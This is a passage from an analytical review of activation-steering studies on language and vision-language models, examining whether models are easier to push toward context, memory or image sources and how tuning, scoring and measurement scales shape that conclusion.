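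*Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result for a Qwen2.5 model. When the image and text disagreed, 32.7% of the model's answers matched the image and 55.3% matched the text, or 37% on the measure Zhang and colleagues used. The default preference also depended on image quality. A newer Qwen3 model leaned slightly toward the image (47% to 42%), but when the researchers blurred the image heavily, it followed the text 85% of the time and the image 3%. It could still answer 65% of the questions from the blurred image alone.

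The assumption is better supported for images against memory. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found that three families of models follow the image by default and need a small set of attention heads to answer from memory instead. *Insight Over Sight* (2025) reports that nine models relied too much on memory in about 20% of queries, especially yes-or-no questions like the one about the blue apples. But Jia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, found that the models they tested tended to favour memory over external evidence. None of these groups tested the models on Tang and colleagues' prompts, and all three of Tang and colleagues' models had extra training that could have changed the default.

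The conflict between memory and text matters most. In the text-only experiments described earlier, many models followed a false passage when the prompt contained no instruction to do otherwise. If Tang and colleagues' models do the same, pushing them toward memory means overriding their preference for the text, and success would count against the claim that reinforcing a preference is easier.

One possible defence of the asymmetry is that the prompts themselves favour the forward source. Under the memory–text prompt, the model should answer from its own knowledge if the listed reasons are wrong. Under the tram prompt, it should prioritise the image if image and text disagree. The template for image–memory conflicts begins with a request to describe what is visible, and the blue-apple question is about the picture. Instructions like these can reverse a model's default, as the GPT-5.5 results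 showed, so they may have made the forward source the default on much of this material. In that case the asymmetry could be real, but partly because a reverse push would have to overcome the instructions as well as any preference the model had without them.

### How the tuning and scoring favoured forward pushes

Tang and colleagues chose the strength of each intervention on a tenth of their test traces, about 50 per model, by finding the setting that gave the highest average probability of "no conflict" according to the probe. For image–memory and memory–text conflicts, "no conflict" means that the model hasn't followed the reverse source. A successful reverse push, such as getting a model to call a blue apple red, would therefore lower this score. So the procedure selected strengths that were good for forward pushes, and the researchers used the same strengths in both directions.

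For all three models, the researchers chose a steering strength of 1, the largest of the five values they tried, so a stronger push might have worked better. The push may also have been very small compared with the activations. An activation in these models is a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. If those numbers were typically around 0.5 in size, the activation would have a length of about 30, and adding a vector of length 1 would shift it by about 3% of that length.

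Tang and colleagues took their steering method from Zhang and colleagues, who had found that too small a vector makes no noticeable difference and too large a one produces repetitive nonsense. Zhang and colleagues scaled their vector to roughly the length of the activation and raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of text answers from 35.4% to 63.6%, against its slight preference for images. When they steered three other models against their defaults, the target source's share rose by 20 to 33 percentage points. All of these tests steered against the default, so they can't show whether steering toward it is easier. But they suggest that a weak push could account for some of the failures that Tang and colleagues attribute to resistance in the model.

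The scoring also differed between the two directions, because the judge compared each answer with the source the push was aiming for. It had to quote a supporting passage when the push was toward text, but relied on its own knowledge of the world when the push was toward memory. Relying on general knowledge works for claims about heart attacks but makes little sense for pictures. If a reverse push gets a model to say that the apples in a particular picture are red, general knowledge about apples can't confirm it. The judge may reasonably mark the claim "unknown", so the support rate wouldn't rise even though the push had worked.

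A fair comparison would need a strength tuned separately for each direction and a score that records which of the two answers the model gave.

### The source-reliability hypothesis

Tang and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from an "internal source-reliability prior", a built-in tendency to treat some sources as more reliable than others. This would make a model harder to steer away from the source it trusts. They think the tendency comes from instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches models to follow requests, because it biases models toward context that the user provides.

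A bias toward user-provided context doesn't fit the pattern they found:

| Conflict | Easier direction if models favour user-provided context | Easier direction reported |
|---|---|---|
| Image against memory | Toward the image (forward) | Forward |
| Image against text | No prediction, since the user provides both | Forward |
| Memory against text | Toward the text (reverse) | Forward |

It predicts the right result for one conflict and the wrong result for another. The last row is also hard to reconcile with Farahani and colleagues' claim that it is easier to induce copying from context than recall from memory.

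The broader hypothesis could be true even if this explanation is wrong. A model might prefer images to text, and its own knowledge to dubious lists, for some other reason. To test that, researchers would need to measure which source a model prefers independently of which way it is easier to push, because otherwise the hypothesis just restates the result. They could start with the model's unaided answers.

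Tang and colleagues anticipate the objection that their dataset produced the asymmetry. They reply that it can't be an artefact of how they built the data, because it appears in three models with different architectures. Finding it in all three does make an accident of one model's training less likely. But this is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, because R1-Onevision and Ocean-R1 share a parent model and an architecture. More importantly, the experiment used the same kinds of prompts, definition of forward, tuning rule and scoring method for all three models. If any of these favours the forward direction, it will do so in every model.

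The experiment therefore supports the claim that pushing these models toward the true source worked better than pushing them toward the false one. Tang and colleagues could use their existing traces to test whether preference has a separate effect. They could sort the traces by the source each model followed before any push, then compare the two directions within each group, with strengths tuned for both. The informative group is the one containing the blue apples, where the model prefers the false source. In that group, models should be easier to push further toward memory if preference is what matters, and easier to push back toward the image if truth is what matters.

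## Is copying from context easier to induce than recall from memory?

Farahani and colleagues found that copying was easier to induce than recall in three small models. A modest push made the models copy a name from the passage in the prompt, wherever in the prompt the researchers applied it. Making the models answer from memory took a push ten times as strong, worked at only one position and made the output less fluent. But the researchers had prompted the models to copy, which may account for part of the difference. The experiment also compares context with memory, so it doesn't settle whether a model is easier to push toward the source it already prefers.

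### Two kinds of passage

The three models are Gemma 2 and T5Gemma from Google, with about 2 billion parameters each, and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion. T5Gemma has one network that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer, while the other two use a single network for both. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, covered only the Google models, and a revision added OLMo 2.

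To build their steering vector, they needed prompts that make a model copy from context and prompts that make it recall from memory. They used an OpenAI model to write about 7,600 one-sentence passages covering 27 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Every passage is 12 to 16 words long and mentions a false answer exactly once. A relevant passage also names the subject of the question and states the false answer as fact. An irrelevant passage doesn't name the subject and is about an everyday topic such as cooking or gardening.

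In the Elkhorn Ridge example, a model that has read the relevant passage tends to copy from it and answer "the Americas". After the irrelevant passage about heirloom seeds, the model has to rely on memory and, if it knows the fact, answers "Antarctica". The steering vector is the average activation in the second condition minus the average in the first.

The *recall push* adds this vector at a positive strength when the model is copying, to make it answer "Antarctica" instead of "the Americas". The *copying push* adds it at a negative strength when the model is recalling, to make it answer "the Americas" even though the seeds have nothing to do with the ridge.

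Farahani and colleagues tried each push at three positions: the false answer in the passage ("Americas"), the subject ("Elkhorn Ridge") and the last token of the prompt. They pushed one layer at a time, with strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in both directions. They tested on short factual questions from two datasets, PopQA and PEQ.

### What each push achieved

| | Copying push | Recall push |
|---|---|---|
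| Strength | −3 | +30 |
| Positions where it works | False answer, subject or last token | False answer only |
| Effect on perplexity | Slight rise | Sharp spikes |

At the other two positions, the recall push made the models copy much less, but they didn't go back to giving the true answer. So it is easier to stop a model from copying than to make it recall.

The tenfold difference in strength is only a rough estimate, because the experiments included no strengths between 3 and 30. Recall failed at 3 and succeeded at 30, so it might need any strength from just over 3 up to 30. Copying might need anything from just over 1 up to 3. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from a little over 1 to almost 30.

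**Perplexity** measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Researchers use perplexity to check whether steering has damaged a model's output, because garbled text usually scores much higher than fluent text. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had chosen each one from four equally likely options. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that some damage is to be expected at high steering strengths.

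A rise in perplexity isn't always a sign of damage, though. Suppose the unsteered model, with the false passage in its context, gives the copied answer, "Americas", a probability of 80% and the correct answer, "Antarctica", 2%. As one-token answers, these have perplexities of 1.25 and 50. The correct answer is fluent, but its perplexity is 40 times higher because the passage made it unlikely. How much this matters here depends on which model computes the perplexity and what text is in its context.

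The next table gives exact-match rates, the share of answers identical to a reference answer. Each figure is the highest rate across layers, with the push applied at the false answer and the passage placed before the question.

| Model | Recall push, PopQA | Recall push, PEQ | Copying push, PopQA | Copying push, PEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 43% | 3% | 3% |
| T5Gemma | 70% | 68% | 21% | 31% |
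| OLMo 2 | 52% | 54% | 8% | 10% |

Match rates are much higher in the supposedly hard direction than in the easy one. This is probably because a match means the *true* answer in both directions, though the caption that lists the rates doesn't specify this. If so, Gemma 2's 3% means that it almost never gave the true answer when pushed to copy, so the push worked. But the 3% doesn't show how often the model copied, because an answer that was neither true nor planted would also count as a non-match. If a match instead means the planted answer, Gemma 2 copied at most 3% of the time, and copying was not easy to induce.

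On either reading, models often recalled the answer once the push toward recall was large enough and in the right place. Recall was harder to induce only in that the push had to be larger and worked in fewer places.

These rates come from the revised paper. In the first version, the PEQ peaks for the recall push were 53% for Gemma 2 and 74% for T5Gemma, and those for the copying push were 38% and 39%. The recall rates are fairly close in the two versions, but Gemma 2's copying rate dropped from 38% to 3%. The earlier caption doesn't give the order of passage and question, which could explain the change. The first version also describes a sample of only 50 questions per benchmark, which would put a margin of about 14 percentage points on either side of a rate near 50%. (A rate of 53% isn't possible with 50 questions, so at least some of the figures must come from a different sample.)

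The paper is also inconsistent about where the recall push works. Several captions in the revised version say it works from all positions, while the main text says it works only from the false answer. The captions for the copying push use the same wording, which is correct there, so it was probably carried over by mistake. The main text is more reliable and matches the abstract.

### Suppression and reactivation

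Farahani and colleagues explain the difference by describing recall as a suppression process and copying as a reactivation process. They base this on measurements of how strongly the model attends to the subject and to the false answer, how much the MLP blocks contribute to each candidate answer, and how the answers' probabilities change across layers. In the revised version, the measurements for Gemma 2 cover 1,434 PopQA questions with the passage first.

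In the Elkhorn Ridge example, the recall push would work as follows:

1. Before the push, the model's attention is locked onto "Americas" in the passage.
2. The vector alters the activation at that token. This disrupts the attention to it straight away, and the attention drops in later layers.
3. Attention to "Elkhorn Ridge" rises.
4. The MLP blocks, which often retrieve stored facts, contribute slightly more to the answer.
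5. "Antarctica" overtakes "Americas" as the most probable answer.

The researchers compare the second step to jamming a signal. The memory is present throughout, but it is weaker than the signal from the passage and can determine the model's answer only once that signal is blocked.

Pushing a model to copy from context has to change less than pushing it to recall from memory, because the false answer and a mechanism for copying it are already in place, one in the prompt and the other in the model. The push turns the model's attention back to the passage, and the MLP blocks then promote the information that attention retrieves.

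This account would also explain why position matters for recall. A push at the last token comes too late, because the model has already taken its answer from the passage. A push at the subject doesn't hide the false answer, and the researchers think it may even strengthen the link between the subject and that answer. Copying doesn't require hiding anything, so a push can work at any of the three positions.

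The evidence is weakest for the fourth step, the recall itself. The researchers describe the increase in the MLP contribution as slight and statistically weak. The attention results are clearer, but they show only that attention and the answer change together. To show that the shift in attention causes the answer to change, researchers would have to alter attention directly, without adding the vector. The parts of the network involved may also vary from one conflict to the next. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention heads that favoured context or memory switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

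A simpler explanation is that a strength of +30 destroys the information at the false answer's token. If the vector is the plain difference between the average activations for relevant and irrelevant passages, we can put the relevant average at 0 on a scale and the irrelevant average at 1. A strength of 1 then moves a typical relevant passage from 0 to 1, which should be enough to make it look irrelevant. A strength of 30 moves it to 30, far outside the normal range for either kind of passage. The copying push moves a typical irrelevant passage from 1 to −2, which is also outside the normal range but much closer to it.

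If the recall push works by destroying information, its direction may not matter much. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same token could test this. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) used a similar control in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* when they steered models by how authoritative a claim seemed, and the random vector had a smaller effect than the real one. If a random vector restored recall as well as the recall push does, the experiment would show that models fall back on memory when they can't read the passage, but not that the vector controls which source they choose.

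### A prompt that asks for copying

Farahani and colleagues prompted the models to copy a short answer from the passage if there was one, and otherwise to use their own knowledge. They acknowledge that this prompt may have shaped the behaviour they studied.

When the passage contains the false answer, pushing the model toward recall means working against both the passage and the instruction. Pushing it toward copying is partly consistent with the instruction, since the model is supposed to copy whenever it finds an answer. This could make copying easier to induce even in a model with no preference for either source.

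The instruction also suggests a mundane explanation for the restored recall. The push may wipe out "Americas" in the passage, leaving the model no answer to copy. The model would then answer from memory because the prompt tells it to do so when the passage lacks the answer. This would explain why the push works only at the false answer, the one place where it can remove that answer.

The vector may reflect relevance more than trust. Only the relevant passages name the question's subject, so the difference between the two groups' averages partly captures whether a passage is about that subject. Pushing along the vector could make a passage seem off-topic without lowering the model's confidence in the passage's claims.

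The instruction may also help explain why this result conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that models were easier to push toward memory than toward text. Their prompt favoured memory, so in both cases the easier direction was the one the instructions supported. Repeating both experiments with the instructions reversed would show how much of each asymmetry comes from the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that a prompt's wording can affect whether steering works at all. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared prompts that presented information as an AI agent's stored memory with prompts that presented it as direct context. (Both kinds of information are in the prompt, so "memory" here doesn't mean parametric knowledge.) With the memory framing, a steering vector changed the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of about ten (2.30 on a log scale). A vector built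 in the same way from the direct-context prompts changed it by a factor of only 1.4 (0.32 on a log scale). The first vector pushed in the wrong direction when applied to the direct-context prompts. Farahani and colleagues' vector might also behave differently under another prompt, and they suggest testing this.

### What the comparison leaves out

As Farahani and colleagues describe their experiment, they push a copying model toward recall and a recalling model toward copying. Both pushes oppose what the model is already doing, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcing the model's current behavior is easier than overriding it.

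The two starting points also differ because only the passage that places Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas conflicts with the model's memory. The passage about seeds makes no claim about the ridge, so a model that answers "the Americas" after reading it has copied an unrelated name rather than favored the context's claim over its memory. The researchers describe the copying push as making the model copy *any* token from the context. This may be easy partly because the model doesn't have to work out what the passage claims, which it would need to do to follow a trusted document.

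The materials for the PopQA and PEQ tests also cast some doubt on whether both pushes really are overrides. The researchers used vague sentences, in which the false answer merely appears in some official record, for what they call the "Forcing Recall" evaluation. For the "Forcing Copy" evaluation, they used explicit sentences that state the false answer as fact. These labels can mean two things:

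| What the label describes | Passage used for the recall push | Passage used for the copying push |
|---|---|---|
| What the passage makes the model do | Explicit | Vague |
| What the push makes the model do | Vague | Explicit |

If the first row is right, each push opposes the passage, as the abstract suggests. If the second row is right, the researchers tested the copying push on passages that the models were probably already copying from. The push would then reinforce what the models were doing, so its success at a low strength would be unsurprising. The conclusion of the first version refers to the difficulty of recalling information "from a vague context", which fits the second row better, so the experiment may not compare two overrides.

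Even if one push were clearly easier than the other, the difference might not be specific to knowledge sources. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that models are often easier to steer in one direction than the other along the same dimension.

### Pushing larger models from the last token

Lou and colleagues pushed four larger models both toward context and toward memory. Adding their vector only at the last token restored recall in these models, although Farahani and colleagues couldn't restore it there. On NQ-Swap, the share of answers that Gemma 2 9B gave from memory rose from 32.8% to 80.9%.

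In three of the four models, pushing toward memory also produced the larger gain. The table shows the gains on NQ-Swap in percentage points.

| Model | Push toward memory | Push toward context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 48.1 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23.1 | 6.1 |
| Mistral (7B) | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 8.1 | 19.3 |

On MacNoise, the same three models gained more toward memory, and Qwen3 again gained more toward context. Lou and colleagues also tested other researchers' methods, and seven of those methods showed the same pattern in every model on NQ-Swap. The pattern therefore doesn't seem specific to one way of intervening.

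These results count against a general rule that copying is easier to induce than recall, but they don't refute Farahani and colleagues' findings about their own models. Lou and colleagues counted how many answers changed, while Farahani and colleagues emphasized how strong the push had to be and where it worked. The vectors also differ, since Lou and colleagues' vector partly marks the presence of any passage. Even when strength is the measure, copying isn't always easier to induce. In Shih and colleagues' authority experiment, moving a model away from context took slightly less strength than moving it toward context.

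Lou and colleagues also varied how strongly the context supported the false answer. If recall is hard because the model first has to suppress a dominant signal from the passage, a stronger signal should make the push toward memory less effective. At the weakest of four levels of contextual evidence, the push raised Llama's share of memory answers from 33.7% to 56.8%. At the strongest, it raised the share from 17.1% to 47.9%. The final rate was lower with the strongest evidence, as the suppression account predicts, but the gain was larger (30.8 points against 23.1), so the result supports the account only if effectiveness is measured by the final rate.

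## How much of the asymmetry depends on how "easier" is measured?

Even when a push is equally strong in both directions, whether overriding looks easier than reinforcing depends on what researchers measure. Overriding looks easier when they measure the change in percentage points, because the source a model usually ignores has more room to rise. If they instead measure the push needed to reach a high target, reinforcing looks easier because the default source starts closer to it.

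In most of Lou and colleagues' tests, overriding produced the larger change, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues reported. But Lou and colleagues chose the strength of each push separately, and the outcome also depends on where in a layer they applied it.

### A symmetric push that looks lopsided

On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a probability of 50% is 0, 80% is 1.39 and 20% is −1.39. The scale stretches near the ends, so a 10-point increase from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while one from 89% to 99% adds 2.50.

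Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model follows its default source 80% of the time and the other source otherwise, and that steering adds or subtracts a fixed amount of log-odds. Adding 2 raises the log-odds of following the default from 1.39 to 3.39, a probability of about 97%. Subtracting 2 instead lowers them to −0.61, or about 35%.

| Measure | Toward the default | Away from the default | Which looks easier? |
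|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Target source's rate | 80% to 97% | 20% to 65% | |
| Gain in percentage points | 17 | 45 | Overriding |
| Share of headroom used | 84% | 56% | Reinforcing |
| Push needed to reach 95% | 1.56 | 4.33 | Reinforcing |

For the last row, 95% has log-odds of 2.944. The default source starts at 1.386 and the other source at −1.386, so the distance to 95% is 1.56 for the default source and 4.33 for the other.

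The rankings in the table don't depend on the choice of 80%. If the target source starts at a rate *p*, and *k* = *e*^*s* for a push of size *s*, then the gain is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*k* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*k* − 1))

and the share of headroom used is

*p*(*k* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*k* − 1))

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for 0.8 as for 0.2, but the denominator is larger for 0.8, so the default source always gains fewer points. The second expression grows with *p*, so the default source always uses more of its headroom. In this model, the choice of measure determines the ranking, so the ranking doesn't show whether the language model resists.

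This may be one reason Farahani and colleagues' required strengths (−3 for copying, +30 for recall) seem inconsistent with Lou and colleagues' counts of changed answers.

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) distinguish a skewed starting point from real resistance, where a model has room to move but doesn't. They steered models with statements in the prompt, such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean", and then asked whether the model would say other things. With one such statement, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 of the scale in the positive direction of a trait and 0.56 in the negative direction. An equal move upward was impossible, because a model that moves down by 0.56 must have started at 0.56 or higher, which leaves at most 0.44 of the scale above it. Their index divides movement from the baseline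 by the length of the whole scale, not by the room left, so it doesn't remove the effect of limited room.

### Does steering really add to log-odds?

There is published evidence for something close to the simple model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering shifts a model's log-odds by a constant amount per unit of strength, whatever the prompt. In simplified notation:

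ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *aα* + *E*

Here *b* is the model's starting inclination, *α* is the steering strength, *a* is the effect of one unit of strength, and *E* is the evidence supplied by examples in the prompt. The formula was tested mainly on Llama-3.1-8B by asking whether it would say things like "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", with up to 128 example exchanges before the question. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

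That result covers personality traits, not knowledge sources, and the researchers fitted the formula to averages over many questions. The formula works only over a limited range of strengths (−3 to 3 for some traits and −1.5 to 1.5 for others). It also uses the same *a* for positive and negative pushes, so it assumes the symmetry in question here.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, drop that assumption. They found that log-odds rise roughly in a straight line for small strengths, then bend, then flatten. Their explanation is that a large push takes the activation outside the range the later layers can interpret. They fitted the curve

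ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (*aα* + *c*)*D*(*α*) + *b*

where *D* is close to 1 for activations in the normal range and falls toward 0 outside it. *D* has separate settings for positive and negative pushes, so a push can wear out sooner in one direction than in the other. The curve fitted data from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B closely, usually explaining over 95% of the variation. It has nine adjustable numbers, though, so a close fit is not very surprising. As a reason for treating the directions separately, Xu and colleagues cite Miehling and colleagues' asymmetry, some of which comes from headroom.

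*RAPTOR* (2026) uses the same arithmetic as the 95% example to choose a steering strength for each prompt. It subtracts the current log-odds from the target log-odds and divides by the length of a probe's weight vector, so a prompt further from the target gets a stronger push. But the probe computes these log-odds from the activation, and they may not match the model's answers.

Needing a stronger push matters because stronger pushes do more damage. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that, for a simplified model, small pushes in either direction raise the error in predicting ordinary text in proportion to the square of the strength, and it reports a U-shaped error curve in tests on eleven real models. In the invented example, overriding to 95% takes 2.78 times the push that reinforcing to 95% does, so it would do about 7.7 times the damage if both pushes were small enough for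 the rule to apply. A reliable override would therefore do more damage than equally reliable reinforcement, even in a model with no special resistance.

### How Lou and colleagues steered four models

Lou and colleagues built their vector, the clean average minus the conflict average, only from questions where the false passage had changed the model's answer from the correct one to the planted one. They used the layer where the angle between the two averages was largest, excluding the final layer when it mostly reflected the answer the model had already chosen. This was layer 10 for Llama 3.1, layer 16 for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and layer 21 for Qwen3.

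On NQ-Swap, the researchers used 70% of the questions to build the vector, 15% to choose the strengths and 15% for the final results. As a control, they built a second vector from a random split of the prompts, and it barely changed the answers. But two random halves have nearly the same average, so unless they lengthened this vector, it gave the model a much smaller push than the real one.

The table sorts their results by each model's default. Each gain is in percentage points, with the change in log-odds in brackets.

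| Dataset and model | Default, unsteered | Other source, unsteered | Reinforcing | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 | Context, 49.4% | Memory, 33.7% | +6.1 (0.24) | +23.1 (0.95) |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 | Context, 52.6% | Memory, 32.8% | +12.8 (0.53) | +48.1 (2.16) |
| NQ-Swap, Mistral | Context, 45.8% | Memory, 42.2% | +14.4 (0.58) | +16.8 (0.68) |
| NQ-Swap, Qwen3 | Memory, 46.5% | Context, 36.7% | +8.1 (0.32) | +19.3 (0.79) |
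| MacNoise, Llama 3.1 | Memory, 46.1% | Context, 27.3% | +11.4 (0.46) | +5.5 (0.26) |
| MacNoise, Gemma 2 | Memory, 45.5% | Context, 25.4% | +31.4 (1.38) | +15.2 (0.70) |
| MacNoise, Mistral | Memory, 50.3% | Context, 23.8% | +11.3 (0.46) | +7.3 (0.37) |
| MacNoise, Qwen3 | Memory, 50.8% | Context, 22.2% | +3.7 (0.15) | +12.9 (0.64) |

On NQ-Swap, all four models gained more toward the source they didn't prefer, but on MacNoise, three of the four gained more toward their preferred source.

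Switching from percentage points to log-odds doesn't change which push is more effective in any row. For Llama on NQ-Swap, the push toward memory moves the log-odds from −0.68 to 0.27, and the push toward context moves them from −0.02 to 0.22. The first change is about four times the second on either scale. For Llama on MacNoise, the push toward memory is about twice as effective in percentage points and 1.7 times as effective in log-odds. The scale makes little difference because nearly all these rates lie between 20% and 80%, where log-odds rise almost linearly with the rate.

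A model's default source doesn't predict which direction is easier in this table. Llama, Gemma and Mistral default to context on NQ-Swap and to memory on MacNoise, but they gain more when pushed toward memory on both datasets. Qwen3 defaults to memory on both but gains more when pushed toward context. This may be because the strengths Lou and colleagues chose for each model happened to favour one direction.

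### Changing the default while keeping the strengths

A further set of tests helps with this, because the researchers kept each model's vector and strengths from NQ-Swap and applied them to other datasets. ParaConflict contains false paragraphs, such as one about Michael Jordan's football career. CounterFact inserts false statements about things like a person's religion or citizenship. MemoTrap asks for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, for example "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" as the last word. (Memory supplies "fonder", and the instruction counts as context.)

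The changes for Qwen3, in log-odds, were:

| Dataset | Default, unsteered | Reinforcing | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | Memory, 50.4% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| MemoTrap | Memory, 83.8% | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| CounterFact | Context, 67.1% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| ParaConflict | Context, 95.8% | 0.19 | 2.73 |

When Qwen3's default changes from memory to context, the easier direction changes too, and overriding wins every time. The strengths are the same in all four rows, so a push that was simply too strong in one direction can't explain this. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen3, overriding produced the larger change in log-odds in nine of the eleven cases with a clear default. The exceptions were Llama and Gemma on MacNoise. (In a twelfth case, Gemma on CounterFact, the unsteered rates were almost equal.)

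Strengthening the default within one dataset has a similar effect. When Lou and colleagues strengthened the evidence for the false answer, Llama's unsteered context rate rose from 49.4% to 73.5%. The effect of pushing toward memory then grew in both percentage points and log-odds (from 0.95 to 1.49), while the log-odds effect of pushing toward context shrank from 0.24 to 0.07.

I would not conclude from this that models are inherently easier to override, though, because log-odds calculated from an overall rate can mislead. Lou and colleagues had the models always output their most probable next token. An unsteered rate of 80% therefore means that the model followed its default on 80% of the questions, sometimes by a narrow margin and sometimes by a wide one, not that it had an 80% chance of doing so on each question.

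Take two sets of five questions, each with the log-odds that the model follows its default:

| | Log-odds for each question | Unsteered | Push of 2 toward the default | Push of 2 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5, 4, 1, 1, −4 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Set B | 5, 4, 3, 3, −1 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Every question moves by exactly 2 in every case, but only overriding seems to work in set A and only reinforcing seems to work in set B. The difference comes from how many questions lie close to the dividing line on each side, which you can't tell from the overall rate.

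Some questions in the experiment were far from the line. When a passage placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, Llama kept answering "Africa" even when pushed toward memory at a strength of 3. If NQ-Swap and the other datasets resemble set A, overriding would score higher even in a model that responds equally to both pushes. We would need the log-odds for each question to decide between these explanations.

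### Unequal strengths and missing outputs

In the main experiment, the researchers chose the best strength for each direction separately. This is sensible for building a useful tool, but the two gains listed in the same row may come from pushes of different strengths.

Their results for Llama at a range of strengths allow one comparison at equal size. On ParaConflict, where Llama defaults to context, they report results at both +1.4 and −1.4:

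| | Toward memory (overriding) | Toward context (reinforcing) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered rate | 15.9% | 81.8% |
| Steered rate | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 68.8 | 17.0 |
| Share of headroom used | 82% | 93% |
| Change in log-odds | 3.38 | 2.91 |
| Valid outputs, of 1,711 | 1,697 | 1,292 |
| Steered rate if invalid outputs count as failures | 84.0% | 74.6% |

This resembles the invented example. Overriding looks four times as effective in percentage points, reinforcing looks slightly better relative to headroom, and the two differ little in log-odds.

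As the last two rows show, the push toward context left 419 fewer valid outputs, about a quarter of the total, and the 98.8% covers only the valid ones. If the missing outputs count as failures, the push toward context reduced the share of context answers from 81.8% to 74.6%. It's unclear what made them invalid, since the scoring rules put empty and off-topic replies under "neither" and keep them in the total. The log-odds figure is also sensitive to small differences in the context rate this close to 100%. At a strength of −1.2, the context rate was 96.8%, only two points lower, but the change in log-odds was 1.91 instead of 2.91.

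How Lou and colleagues built the vector may explain some of the lost outputs. A strength of +1.4 moves a typical conflict prompt slightly past the clean average, while −1.4 moves it away from both averages. Pushes of equal length therefore don't produce equally unusual activations, and this vector puts the context direction at a disadvantage whichever source the model prefers.

The point within a layer where the vector goes in matters as well. The main results add it at the end of the layer. The researchers also tried adding it halfway through, after the attention block and before the MLP block, and chose new strengths for this version. The gains on NQ-Swap, in percentage points, were:

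| Model | End of layer: reinforcing | End of layer: overriding | Mid-layer: reinforcing | Mid-layer: overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.1 | 23.1 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 12.8 | 48.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 14.4 | 16.8 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8.1 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 14.4 |

For Mistral and Qwen3, a shift of half a layer reverses which direction looks easier, even though the models and questions stay the same. It would be hard to attribute that reversal to how much a model generally relies on a source.

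### Answers that match neither source, and questions left out

The main results give only how often the model answered from the source it was pushed toward, so they don't show where the extra answers came from. On MacNoise, Llama's rate of answering from memory rose by 11.4 points. All of that gain could have come from the 26.6% of replies that contained both answers or neither before the push, with no change in the replies that gave the context answer.

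Xu and colleagues offer a way to separate these effects by calculating one log-odds for the model's preference between two answers and another for its utility, the probability that it gives either of them. Suppose a model shown the false passage about France gives "Paris" a probability of 18%, "Lyon" 72% and everything else 10%. After a strong push, the probabilities are 16%, 4% and 80%. The preference has reversed from 4 to 1 for Lyon to 4 to 1 for Paris, or from −1.39 to 1.39 in log-odds. But the model gives the right answer slightly less often than before, because most of its output is now something else. The push therefore looks like a failure if we count memory answers, but very successful if we measure only the preference.

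The choice of questions also favours memory. Lou and colleagues kept only facts that each model knew, so a model pushed toward memory always has a correct answer to recover. If the questions included facts the model never learned, the same push would do worse, while a model pushed toward context could still use the passage.

### What the pushes cost, and where else they work

Documents aren't labeled as true or false in deployment, so a constant push would also affect questions with no conflict. Lou and colleagues measured this effect for Llama on questions it had answered correctly, without any conflicting passage, so its unsteered accuracy is 100% by construction.

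| Dataset | Default in a conflict | Accuracy with push toward memory | Accuracy with push toward context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | Context | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | Memory | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| MemoTrap | Memory | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | Context | 88.8% | 91.7% |

Pushing toward context did more harm than pushing toward memory on only one of the four datasets, ParaConflict, though the researchers comment that it does so on some datasets. On the other three, the push toward memory did more harm, which is odd if it simply makes the model rely on what it knows. On MacNoise, that push made the model lose almost a fifth of the answers it could already give from memory. The vector evidently disturbs recall as well as the choice between sources.

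On three of the four datasets, pushing the model toward its default lost more correct answers than pushing it away, so there is no sign here that overriding the default is more harmful. The strength of the push again differed between the two directions, so this comparison is no more reliable than the others.

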